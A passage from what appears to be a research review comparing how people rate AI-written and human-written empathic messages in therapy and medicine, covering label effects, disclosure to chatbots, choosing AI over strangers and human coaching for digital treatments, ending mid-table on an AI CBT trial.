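This looks more like a bonus for people than a penalty for AI. ChatGPT's replies kept their scores when they were no longer labeled human, while the students' replies scored higher even though their label had not changed. Perhaps raters who see both sources side by side give extra credit to the person. But the study had no group that rated the replies blind a second time, so the six months between ratings or the loss of 29 participants could also explain the rise. The researchers compared the groups as a whole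 and did not track individual raters.

*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes a quicker version that Pareek and Jain ran later. They had 84 graduate students in clinical psychology rate therapy excerpts, three from human sessions and three from a customised GPT-4. Without labels, the students rated the AI excerpts higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. The researchers then swapped the labels, and the AI excerpts, now labelled human, stayed ahead. This result adds little by itself, because the label gave an advantage to excerpts the students already preferred. In the third phase, with the true labels, the human excerpts overtook the AI's on all three qualities, so in this sample knowing the source outweighed whatever had made the AI text look better. However, all the students went through the phases in the same order, and by the end they knew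 that the researchers had misled them. They were also training to be therapists, so they had reason to hope that the human excerpts would do better.

### "AI supervised by a human"

Real services are more likely to combine human and AI work than to fit either label. A clinic that has a psychologist check an AI's drafts would want to know whether patients who learn this treat the messages as human, AI, or something in between.

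The most direct evidence is an unsigned student paper, *Impact of Therapist Type and Gender on Perceived Empathy in Psychotherapy*. At James Cook University's campuses in Australia and Singapore, 313 people read a transcript of about 2,000 words in which a therapist helps a man with problem gambling. Participants were told that the therapist was a human, an AI working without direct supervision, or an AI whose transcripts a human therapist periodically reviews. The average scores for perceived empathy were 12.44 for the human, 11.96 for the supervised AI and 10.11 for the AI alone.

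In these results, a single sentence about periodic review reversed about four-fifths of the drop caused by the AI label. The difference between the human and the supervised AI was not statistically significant, but it could plausibly have been anything from a small advantage for the AI to a 1.35-point advantage for the human, more than half of the full gap between human and AI. I would not design a service around this paper, which also leaves the author's name and the course blank on the title page and lists twice as many participants in one table as took part.

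Published experiments with exactly this label are hard to find, and the closest study suggests the opposite. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) compared three labels on medical advice: human, AI, and human with AI. In the first study, 1,050 participants rated advice labeled "human" higher than advice labeled "AI" on empathy (*d* = 0.27) and reliability (*d* = 0.28), and higher than advice labeled "human + AI" by similar margins (0.26 and 0.29). They rated "human + AI" no better than AI alone. A second study found the same pattern.

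Both results could be right, because medical advice is not therapy and the two labels describe different arrangements. People who read "An AI whose work a therapist reviews" learn that a human is supervising the AI, while people who read "Human + AI" may think a doctor has handed part of the job over. In the surveys, people similarly welcomed adding a human to an AI but resented adding an AI to a human.

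*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, among 1,276 adults, a physician who used no AI scored 4.00 for empathy, compared with 3.80 for one who used it for administration and 3.72 for one who used it for treatment. Ratings of competence and trustworthiness were also lower for physicians who used AI, as was people's willingness to make an appointment. Using AI for paperwork leaves the consultation unchanged, or might free some time for it, so the lower empathy rating probably reflects an attitude toward doctors who use AI.

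Text written by a human and an AI together may still be better than text written by either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 healthcare professionals rated explanations for end-of-life decisions in intensive care. They gave a score of 4 or more to an estimated 85% of the texts that a physician had revised from an AI draft, compared with about 43% of those by a physician alone and 42% of those by an AI alone. The texts themselves differed, so this result is about the writing, not the labels. A clinic might therefore get its best messages by having clinicians revise AI drafts, but lose some of the benefit when it tells patients how the messages were written.

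### When raters do not know the source

Blind comparisons suggest that lower quality is not the only reason people like AI messages less, so the label is not a harmless shortcut for judging them. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) cites a systematic review of 15 studies that compared AI with human clinicians, in which pooled data from 13 favoured the AI on perceived empathy. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that AI was also rated higher on compassion in four experiments with 556 participants.

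*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared licensed therapists' answers to real questions on Counsel Chat, a public message board, with answers to the same questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. The researchers did not mention AI to the 150 US adults and 23 licensed therapists who rated the answers. Both groups tended to rate the AI answers higher for clarity, support and respect. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable.

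When asked whom they would turn to, about three quarters of the lay participants preferred a human therapist, and none strongly preferred an AI. Still, more than 40% said they were likely to use an AI for such questions. Of the therapists, 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend an AI for the kind of advice given in therapy.

Therapists answering strangers on a message board for free may not write as they would to patients, which would favor the AI in this comparison. The AI answers were also much longer, and readers may take length as a sign of attention. Lamm and colleagues ran a harder test, in which an experienced therapist wrote the human replies and clinicians judged them, and the AI replies still compared well.

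Some raters who weren't told the source of a reply still worked it out, and their guesses could have affected them as a label would. Lamm and colleagues had predicted that their clinicians would do no better than chance at telling the sources apart, but the clinicians identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI ones. In Wang's study, participants correctly identified the sources of both answers to a question about 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 16% expected from guessing. Recognizing the source seems not to have mattered much for Wang's lay participants, whose ability to spot the AI did not predict their ratings.

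The strongest blind comparison is *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), a randomised, double-blind study of whole conversations published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers tested a system they had built for the company Limbic. In the study, 227 participants had a live, unscripted text session with a general language model, the same model plus Limbic's clinical reasoning software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Then 22 expert clinicians read anonymous transcripts and scored them on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, the standard measure of competence in delivering CBT.

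The models with Limbic's software scored higher than the human therapists, and 43% higher than the same models without it. According to the company, about three quarters of the sessions with its software scored higher than the top tenth of human sessions. The participants rated the AI and human therapists about equally, so the experts saw a difference in technique that the participants did not report.

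Limbic sells the software, and the human group was six therapists, according to the care provider Emora Health. They worked by text, which removed their voices and faces and left the medium that suits a language model best. I still think the result is real. It replaces the picture from an earlier comparison, reported by the American Psychiatric Association, in which human therapists outperformed ChatGPT-3.5, a model several generations old, at setting an agenda, asking for feedback and applying CBT techniques.

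A transcript can score well on warmth even when the chatbot misses what matters most, such as a possible sign of suicide risk, because warmth scales do not test for it. Quartz describes a chatbot that received the message "I just lost my job", followed by a question about New York bridges taller than 25 metres, and answered with a list of bridges.

### Both effects in one experiment

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), brings the two findings together. People rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, but they rate the same text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. The review calls these "dueling effects", and a companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, pools the studies. The review also describes the paradox that people still prefer human empathy, even though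 they sometimes rate AI's higher and even when they have to wait for a person.

Researchers have to vary the real source and the label separately to see which has the larger effect. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did so with 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment (641 participants after exclusions), the AI's advice scored higher than the human advice under every label, and the label had no significant effect. But the researchers had excluded 288 people who failed to recall which label they had seen, and that many failures suggests the label was easy to miss.

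The second experiment (500 participants) repeated the label on every page, with a small picture of a person or a robot. This time, advice labeled as AI scored lower on overall quality (*d* = 0.26) and on emotional empathy (*d* = 0.21), one of the two parts of empathy that were also rated lower in Rubin's studies. Text written by the AI was still rated higher than text written by people, and on overall quality this advantage was twice the size of the label effect.

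Festor and colleagues conclude that wording affects people's judgments more than beliefs about authorship do. That seems fair for their material, though they play down what happened once people noticed the label. Their participants were also reading advice meant for somebody else, whereas Rubin's had just described their own trouble and were waiting for an answer. People in that position have more reason to care whether a human is replying.

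Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a relationship in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They had 492 students spend 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers beforehand, taking them from real students or from characters invented by PaLM 2, a Google language model. When everyone believed the partner was human, participants felt closer to the AI than to the real students after the personal questions, apparently because the AI's characters revealed more about themselves. The AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether the answers came from a human or the AI, and made participants' own answers about 8% shorter.

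| Experiment | What people judged | Real source | Source label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | A reply to their own experience | AI throughout | Human label ahead, *d* = 0.34 (empathy) |
| Zhao | The same | AI throughout | Human label ahead, *d* = 0.47 (empathy) |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Advice to someone else | AI ahead, *d* = 0.41 (quality) | No significant effect |
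| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Advice to someone else | AI ahead, *d* = 0.53 (quality) | Human label ahead, *d* = 0.26 (quality) |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness to a partner | No significant effect overall | Human label ahead, *d* of about 0.24 |

The last figure is calculated from the published averages. The label doesn't always have an effect in these experiments, and where it does, the effect is small to medium. *Beyond the Assigned Label* (2026) reports null findings from a randomised test of 187 people who each had one session with a mental health chatbot, with only some knowing it was an AI. A live conversation gives people much more to go on than a single reply, and the label may matter less as the conversation continues. The sample may also have been too small to detect an effect of this size.

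As far as the study designs show, none of these participants was a patient in treatment. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone who had mental health difficulties or was in psychotherapy.

### Does empathy need a sender who feels?

The label effect could be a prejudice that will fade as people get used to chatbots, or people could be right that something is missing. The argument for the second view starts with the effort involved in human empathy, which takes time, attention and emotional energy, as *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an Association for Psychological Science article on Ong's review, explains. If a friend gives up an hour to talk to you on the phone, you can take that as evidence that you matter to them, whereas a chatbot would talk to anyone for an hour.

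Authenticity is a related worry. "I'm so sorry this happened to you" reports a feeling. If the program has no feelings, the sentence is false, even if it fits the occasion. A person who comforts you also has something at stake, because comfort is part of a relationship in which each of you may need the other later. Some researchers, including Molly Crockett of Princeton University, therefore distinguish "thin" from "thick" empathy. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* discusses the philosopher Kreitmair, who separates the expression of empathy from mutual recognition and from a clinician's responsibility for a patient.

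However, the benefit to the person receiving the words may not depend on any of this. The psychologist Mark Thornton argues that a language model synthesizes how vast numbers of people have comforted each other, with individual blunders averaged out, so the empathy was human to begin with. Paul Bloom, Michael Inzlicht and others, whose work Festor and colleagues review, point out that human empathy is scarce and that we give it more readily to people we love than to strangers, whereas an AI does not get tired.

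Therapy does not fit easily with the argument that people value empathy because it demands something of the giver. A therapist is paid, sees one client after another, and can help someone while feeling very little. Clients know this, and many still believe that the concern is real. They seem to need a person who is capable of caring and has chosen to pay attention.

No person wrote any of the replies in Rubin's studies, so a writer's real feelings cannot explain why the replies labeled human did better. Believing that the writer had feelings was enough. This counts against the view that only real empathy can comfort, but it doesn't help clinics much, since they could use it only by deceiving their patients.

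People marked down the AI's sympathy more than its understanding, which fits the argument that they value empathy for the effort and authenticity behind it. A general dislike of AI should have lowered both ratings equally. But Reis and colleagues found that the AI label lowered the perceived reliability of medical advice as much as its empathy, and the reliability of a fact about a drug doesn't depend on the effort or feeling behind it. The label didn't affect comprehensibility, so people were not simply marking everything down. Blake's listeners found less empathy in the treatment labeled as AI and also expected less from it. I suspect people doubt both whether a machine can care and whether it is competent. Better evidence of results could reduce the doubt about competence, but the doubt about caring might remain however strong that evidence is.

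The same words have much of their effect under either label. In Kleinert's experiment, closeness rose by 1.03 points over the conversation among people who believed they were talking to an AI, and by 1.21 among those who believed they were talking to a human.

However, people gave these ratings minutes after a message, and testing whether they benefit later takes a treatment trial. On the other side, the hardest observation to explain away is the one about waiting. Some of Rubin's participants preferred a person who would read their story without replying over a program that would answer at once, so there was no human reply for an AI to improve on.

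## Fear of judgment, disclosure and the effect of choosing

Some of Rubin's participants chose to wait for a person, but other people would rather no person read their story. A listener who can care about you can also think less of you. Someone with an embarrassing problem may fear being judged more than they value being cared about, which makes human involvement a drawback for them.

### Choosing between an AI and a stranger

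Shi and colleagues ran three online studies with 1,951 participants to measure how people weigh the two. Each participant wrote a few sentences about a significant emotional experience from the past month. They rated, on seven-point scales, what it would be like to share it with an AI chatbot and with another participant, and said which partner they would prefer. The ratings covered emotional support, judgment, confidentiality and advice. The questions on judgment included whether they would worry about the impression they made and whether they could be honest about their emotions.

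Most people chose the AI (75.5% in the first study, 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third). Across the whole sample, people expected a human to be more supportive than an AI (*d* = 0.43), but also more judgmental (*d* = 0.71). They thought an AI was slightly more likely to keep what they said confidential, and they expected equally good advice from both.

These averages combine two groups with very different expectations. The two thirds who chose the AI expected a human to be hardly more supportive than the AI (by 0.10 points) but much more judgmental (by 1.93 points). The third who chose a human expected one to be far more supportive than the AI (by 2.24 points) and no more judgmental. People who choose a human apparently don't see themselves as accepting more judgment in return for more support.

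Expected support and expected judgment were also the best predictors of choice in Shi and colleagues' studies. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an outcome change as a predictor rises (1 means no relationship). The odds ratios were 3.25 for the human's expected advantage in support, 2.25 for judgment, 1.40 for advice and 1.36 for confidentiality. In the second and third studies, people gave their ratings before choosing, so they were not justifying a choice they had already made. These are still correlations, because the researchers did not manipulate how much judgment people expected.

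The majority chose AI over an anonymous stranger with no training, which may explain why this result differs from the surveys in which most people wanted a human. When Shi and colleagues asked a different sample whom they would choose for talking about personal issues, without specifying a stranger, 82.1% named a human and 25.4% named a chatbot (people could name both). The figures of 63 to 76% are therefore weak evidence of how many people would choose an AI over a therapist.

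### Getting the other partner

In the second and third studies, participants then had their five-minute text conversation. The researchers assigned partners at random, regardless of people's choices, and told everyone truthfully which partner they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human was another participant, and both the human and the AI were instructed to listen and respond with empathy. The analysis included 944 people after exclusions. The table compares each group's satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, with that of people who chose the AI and got it.

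| Chose | Talked to | People | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 358 | (comparison group) |
| AI | Human | 258 | −1.22 |
| Human | AI | 171 | −0.78 |
| Human | Human | 157 | −1.30 |

The −0.78 follows from the other differences that the paper reports. People who chose the AI and got it also gave clearly higher ratings for empathy, enjoyment and the wish to continue than both groups that talked to a human. People who had wanted a human but got the AI were about half a point more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but did not differ significantly from them on the other three measures. So the AI had a clear advantage only among people who had chosen it, though it did no worse than a human stranger even among people who had asked for a human.

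The researchers had a language model score the AI's messages for empathy, and the scores did not differ significantly between participants who had chosen the AI and those who had not (*p* = 0.98). The two groups differed in how they received the messages.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to choice, but their design can't separate the effect of choosing an AI from the effect of already liking AI. People who like AI might have rated the conversation just as highly if nobody had asked for their preference. A cleaner test would let some people choose and give others the same partner without asking. Among people who talked to a human, those who had chosen one were no happier than those who had not, which counts against the simplest version of the idea, that people are happier with whatever they asked for.

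The human partners were also a weak comparison for the AI. They wrote about 15 words per turn, while the AI wrote 57, and people who had chosen a human and got one reported 0.69 points less support than they had expected. A trained therapist would probably do better than a stranger recruited for a few dollars, and five minutes is too short to build the kind of relationship that therapy relies on.

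### How one conversation affects the next choice

Afterwards, participants said whether they would rather share their next significant emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared both among people who had first chosen a human and among those who had first chosen the AI. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, where past experience with one kind of partner makes people more likely to choose it again.

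The abstract emphasizes the appeal of AI, but the group sizes suggest that the human conversations changed more minds. Among people who talked to the AI, 67.7% had chosen an AI beforehand, and that share rose by only about two points. Among those who talked to a human, the share choosing an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. This comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly and the study had no group without a conversation.

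A likely reason is that the strangers were kinder than people had feared. After five minutes, participants rated their human partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected a human to be (*d* = 1.02). That is almost as large as the 1.32-point gap they had expected between a human and an AI. Talking to the AI improved people's opinion of AI but could not correct their expectation about humans. Someone who always takes private worries to a chatbot never gets to test that expectation the way a patient doing CBT homework would.

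The shift towards AI is easier to see over a longer period. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Among the 981 people analysed, the share who would choose an AI for personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the month, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

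| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preferences barely changed among people who used the AI daily but kept to non-personal topics. Preferences did shift among people who confided in the AI or were free to. The shift was larger among people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often, but this is a correlation, and people who already liked the AI may have drawn more validation from it.

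I would treat the exact effect sizes with some caution. The personal and non-personal groups already differed by 11 points at the start, which is a lot for groups formed at random. Only 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled were in the final analysis, so dropout and exclusions may have left different kinds of people in each group. The analysis adjusted for initial preference, which helps. The study also recorded whom people said they would turn to, without checking whom they did turn to.

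### Do people tell a machine more?

If a human presence makes some people fear judgment, removing it should help them talk. Researchers tested this long before large language models, using Ellie, an animated interviewer at the University of Southern California. They told one group that Ellie was fully automated and the other, falsely, that a person in another room was watching and controlling her (New Statesman, 2014). According to USC Today, the 239 adults were more honest about their symptoms when they believed that no human was observing. The researchers attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*

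In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues independently varied whether a person or software operated the interviewer and what each participant believed. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less reluctance to disclose and less effort to make a good impression. According to the abstract, the actual operator affected only how usable people found the system.

Users of current systems give similar accounts. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, said, "I don't filter myself as I might with a therapist". Participants in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of personalised health messages, reported telling the system's diary things they would not normally share so easily with other people, such as the death of a relative. These people already liked the software,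 so their accounts cannot show what a typical patient would do.

Experiments with chatbots are less consistent. *Digital Confessions* (2024) compared a human and a chatbot as conversation partners for 286 people. Participants feared judgment less with the chatbot and trusted the human more, but they rated their disclosures as equally intimate with both. The two effects may have cancelled out. Only perceived anonymity directly predicted how intimate the disclosures were.

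*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Guy Laban and colleagues in which 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots. One was introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. People wrote more to Sam, felt that they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. Most suspected that Sam was also a chatbot and hardly anyone was fully deceived, so the researchers attribute the effect to the introduction itself.

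| Study | Partners compared | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | An on-screen interviewer, believed to be automatic or run by a person | Health screening | Less reluctance to disclose if believed automatic |
| *Digital Confessions* | A chatbot or a human | Intimate information | Equally intimate, by people's own ratings |
| Dolan (Laban's experiment) | One chatbot, introduced as a chatbot or a human | Health, work, social life, goals | Longer answers to the "human" |
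| Kleinert and colleagues | A partner labeled AI or human | Increasingly personal questions | Answers about 8% shorter under the AI label |
| Shi and colleagues | A real AI or a real stranger | A recent emotional experience | 29 words per turn to the AI, 21 to the human |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Laban's and Kleinert's measured how much people wrote, while the interviews with Ellie measured whether people held things back. Someone may write more out of politeness to a human reader and still leave out the embarrassing part. There is a hint of this in Laban's data, where answers to the openly artificial chatbot were shorter but more emotional. In Shi's experiment, the AI's longer messages may also have prompted longer answers. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a short review, notes that people disclose more to chatbots that disclose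 something themselves.

In theory, the subject of the conversation also matters. A clinical interview can touch on symptoms that people are ashamed of, whereas Laban asked about work and goals, where participants had little to hide. When nothing is at stake, people's usual inclination to talk to a person may outweigh any fear of judgment. The same short review cites an experiment in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to either an embodied agent or a human interviewer. This fits the idea that any human-like feature adds to the fear of judgment.

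However, the best recent evidence on sensitive subjects does not directly support this idea. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults, from a panel built to represent the population, to imagine using a chatbot about two medical conditions, one more sensitive than the other. Sensitivity made no significant difference to how willing they were to share personal information, and they were slightly less inclined to use a chatbot for the more sensitive condition (2.75 against 2.83 out of 5). But the study had no human alternative for comparison, so a sensitive subject could still make people more guarded with everyone, and especially with a doctor.

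Sample size is a simpler explanation for some of the conflict. Laban's study had 22 people, so its result could easily change in a repeat, and Laban plans a larger study that includes sensitive topics. I would give the older interviews more weight on whether people hold back symptoms, although the human whom participants believed was involved in those studies was a hidden observer, who may be more unnerving than a therapist the patient knows.

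Disclosing more is also not always good for the person. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed chat histories that users had donated and found that, among conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. Distressed people may confide more, so this doesn't show that confiding harms them. But someone who mentions suicide only because no human is listening hasn't told anyone who could come and help.

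### Who leans towards an AI

Nearly all the studies of who prefers AI therapy are surveys. Researchers can randomly assign a label or a partner but not a personality or a disorder, so other differences between people may explain the results.

Fear of closeness may be one reason some people are willing to use AI therapy. Guglielmucci and Di Basilio (2025), in *Predicting Engagement With Conversational Agents in Mental Health Therapy*, surveyed 735 students in Rome about their willingness to receive psychotherapy from an AI alone. Students who feared sharing personal matters with a helping professional were a little more willing, with an odds ratio of at most 1.09 per point on the scale.

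The survey also measured attachment style, a person's habitual way of relating to people they are close to. Avoidant people either deny needing closeness or want it but expect rejection. In the paper's tables, neither avoidant style significantly predicted willingness, and both estimates pointed slightly towards less willingness. Emotional detachment was also associated with less willingness. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that avoidant people are more inclined towards AI.

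The strongest psychological predictor was epistemic trust, a readiness to accept what someone tells you as accurate, relevant and safe to rely on (odds ratio 1.75). The researchers adapted the questionnaire to cover AI, with statements such as "When I have a personal problem, I usually ask AI for advice". People who agree with that are already using AI for much the same purpose, so the finding is close to circular. The paper's counts of single and married respondents also add up to more than its sample, which is another reason for caution.

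Social anxiety is a more direct test because fear of judgment is central to the condition. *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 mostly young adults in 2024 and interviewed 17 of them. Compared with people without social anxiety, those with severe or very severe symptoms had about three times the odds of being more willing to use a chatbot for social anxiety. Mild and moderate symptoms made no clear difference. The severe group had only 14 people and the very severe group 27, so the apparent threshold at severe symptoms may not be real.

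In the interviews, people with severe symptoms valued the chatbot's lack of judgment and its apparent understanding, while those with milder symptoms cared more about whether it was accurate. Willingness had seldom led to use. Of the 111 people with some social anxiety, only nine had used a chatbot for support. Fifty-nine had sought no help of any kind, so for many the alternative to a chatbot would be no help at all.

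Anxiety about AI has less of an opposing effect than one might expect. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling* (2025), 110 people in Hong Kong had a 50-minute session with the same counselling chatbot, and the researchers told half of them it was human. Those people rated the support 7.12 out of 10, while those who knew it was an AI rated it 6.34. The first group's rating fell to 6.61 after they learned the truth.

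Participants were randomly assigned, so the label caused this difference. The paper calls the effect "perceptual fear", but participants' anxiety about AI, measured beforehand, did not correlate significantly with their ratings, so fear in the ordinary sense may not be the cause. Reported stress fell in both groups, from 6.42 to 5.75 with the human label and from 6.45 to 5.91 with the AI label. Both groups had a session, so some of the fall might have happened without one.

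In the Dutch study, people who had never used a chatbot were less willing to confide in one, while age and gender made no significant difference. Using chatbots could build confidence in them, as Shi's 28-day study suggests, or people who already like chatbots could be more likely to use them.

The effect of perceived human involvement can therefore be positive or negative. The same notice that a clinician may read the chat could reassure someone who expects support and make someone who expects judgment hold back. Lee's patients were similarly divided over monitoring. An experiment that gave both kinds of people the same label and averaged their answers could show no effect, even if the label strongly affected both.

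## Human support and whether people keep using a digital treatment

A clinician who might read someone's messages might also notice when the messages stop. That could matter a good deal, because people give up on digital treatment easily. *Enhancing Engagement, Practice Integration, and Skill Learning in Mobile Technology–Delivered Interventions* (Conley, DeLorenzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which college students used a mindfulness app almost daily for ten days, but fewer than half used it at all over the next 30 days. Researchers were working on this problem long before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, and they usually tried to solve it by adding human support.

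### Why a coach might help

Many later coaching studies draw on the explanation in *Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011) of how human support affects whether people keep using a digital treatment. In face-to-face therapy, the therapist both delivers the treatment and gives the patient a reason to come back. In an online course, the website provides the lessons, and a person whom Mohr and colleagues call a coach encourages the patient to use them. The coach may be a clinician, a student or someone with no clinical training.

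Clinical research had little to offer on why coaching works. Mohr and colleagues therefore built their model largely from organisational psychology, which studies how to get large groups of people to follow instructions. Its central idea is accountability, the expectation that you may have to justify what you did or failed to do. The model needs four things:

1. Another person is present, even if only by email.
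2. The patient and the coach agree in advance on what the patient will do, and why.
3. The coach keeps track of whether the patient does it.
4. The patient accepts the coach's right to ask, because the coach seems expert, trustworthy and well-meaning, and gives time and help in return.

The agreement should cover what patients do, not how they feel. People held accountable for the steps of a task tend to do more of it, while people held accountable for the result often do less and feel more distressed, since they only partly control the result. A depressed patient can act on a coach's question about this week's exercises, but often can't act on a question about why their depression score hasn't fallen.

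People tend to defend what they did if they learn only afterwards that they must explain it, and are more likely to examine it if they knew beforehand.

Setting goals and tracking logins can backfire. Patients with a goal of three logins a week may log in just to meet it. Those who feel watched may do less than they would have done alone, so the coach should explain the tracking first and make clear that missing a week has no bad consequences. Mohr and colleagues also expect coaching to matter less to people who already want to do the work, but these people seem to be a minority. The meta-analyses they cite suggest that only about one in eight or nine users of self-guided treatments clearly benefits.

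The model predates generative AI and defines presence as the presence of another human being, but some of its parts depend on a human more than others do. The table is an inference from the model, which does not cover what a machine could take over.

| What the model asks for | Could software supply it? | What still depends on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Clear expectations, agreed in advance | Yes, by proposing a plan and explaining it | Very little |
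| Tracking what the patient does | Yes, more completely than a coach could | Acting on signs of danger |
| Expecting to have to explain yourself | Doubtful | At least the belief that someone will look |
| A supporter who seems expert | Partly | The belief, and real skill once the patient asks something difficult |
| A supporter who seems to care and gives time | Partly | The belief, and regular contact to sustain it |

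Belief alone could provide much of the motivation, since a patient who wrongly thinks that a coach checks the log has the same reason to fill it in as one whose coach really does. But Mohr and colleagues argue that a coach has to keep earning the patient's acceptance, for instance by calling at the agreed times, and that patients may read a lot into small negative signs. A clinic that only implied that someone was watching would therefore soon need a real coach. Belief also can't help a patient who is getting worse. In Mohr and colleagues' model, coaches also watch for deterioration and suicide risk, which is pointless unless a person can act on what they see.

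Most of the research behind the model did not involve patients, and its authors present each part as a hypothesis to test.

### Guided and unguided programmes before generative AI

Trials of older online programmes support the claim that people do more of a course when a person guides them. *Impact of guidance on intervention adherence in computerised interventions* (2022) pooled 22 studies, mostly of programmes for depression and anxiety. People with human guidance got further through the material (*g* = 0.29), and full completion was 12% higher on average. Their odds of finishing were about 1.65 times as high, enough to raise completion from 40% to roughly 52%.

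Comparing a coach with no support doesn't show whether the coach is better than a well-timed automatic message. *Man vs. machine* (2022) pooled 31 randomised trials, with 6,215 people, that compared different types and amounts of online guidance. Human guidance improved adherence more than technological guidance did, with an effect size of 0.26 to 0.29. Its advantage on symptoms was only 0.11, about half of what usually counts as a small effect.

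More people also stayed in the programme with regular guidance than with guidance they had to ask for (odds ratio 1.89), again with no clear difference in symptoms. The accountability model would predict this, because patients can easily avoid a coach who writes only when they do. The counsellors' qualifications had no detectable effect on how well the treatment worked, which is evidence against the idea that the person helps mainly by giving expert treatment. But a student working from a manual may still seem expert to the patient, as the accountability model requires.

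One reason human support adds more to use than to recovery is that logging in is only a rough measure of doing the treatment. Conley and colleagues cite research in which symptoms improved with active use, such as completing tasks and practising skills, but not with time spent passively in the app. People may also benefit least from the sessions they complete only because a coach is waiting. Some people may leave early because they already feel better, and keeping them longer would raise adherence without helping them much.

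Werntz, Amado and colleagues (2023), in *Providing Human Support for the Use of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 31 meta-analyses covering 505 separate studies. Of the 45 effect sizes that compared symptoms with and without human support, 22 significantly favoured support, four significantly favoured going without, and 19 showed no significant difference. This count gives large and small analyses equal weight, and many of the meta-analyses were of low quality. The benefit looked clearer for people with more severe symptoms, which would make sense if depression reduces the energy and concentration that a self-guided course requires.

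One meta-analysis that Werntz and colleagues cite found effects twice as large with support as without it, a much larger benefit than the 0.11 above. Human support probably has a larger advantage over no support than over good automatic feedback.

In *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*, Koelen, Klein and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 801 students in Amsterdam with symptoms of anxiety or depression to an online CBT course with human guidance, the same course with computer guidance, or the university's usual care. The course had seven sessions and a later booster. In the human-guided group, psychologists spent about half an hour per session writing feedback, which reached the student 3.9 days later on average. The computer-guided group got automatic messages encouraging them to continue. Students in both groups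 received reminders when they were inactive and could ask technical questions by chat.

Students guided by a psychologist, who spent half an hour on each session, completed more sessions than computer-guided students (*p* = 0.002), but their anxiety and depression did not improve detectably faster. Neither online group clearly improved faster than students in ordinary care during treatment, though both did marginally better over six months.

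Koelen and colleagues told students whether they were in an online course but not which kind of guidance they had. Some in the computer-guided group may have thought a person was writing to them, particularly because they could ask questions through a chat function. The trial varied actual human involvement, but perceived involvement depended on what students inferred from the messages. If many in the computer-guided group wrongly believed that a person was reading what they wrote, the comparison could have missed a benefit of that belief because both groups received it.

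### What changes when the software can talk

Generative AI changes the division of labour in Mohr's model, because the same software can teach the exercise, ask how it went and respond to the answer. That might be enough to keep people using the treatment without a coach.

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, tested this with Limbic Care, a chatbot that the National Health Service has used within group CBT. The company that makes the chatbot ran the trial. The trial recruited 540 US adults with raised symptoms of anxiety or depression, none of them in therapy, and randomly assigned 322 to the app and 218 to a digital workbook with the same CBT curriculum. The researchers suggested using the materials four times a week, but deliberately gave no guidance and no reminders apart from a weekly survey. They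 paid participants for the surveys but not for using the materials.

| Over six weeks | AI app | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Average times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Average minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes in week 1 → week 6 | 20.6 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 0.5 |
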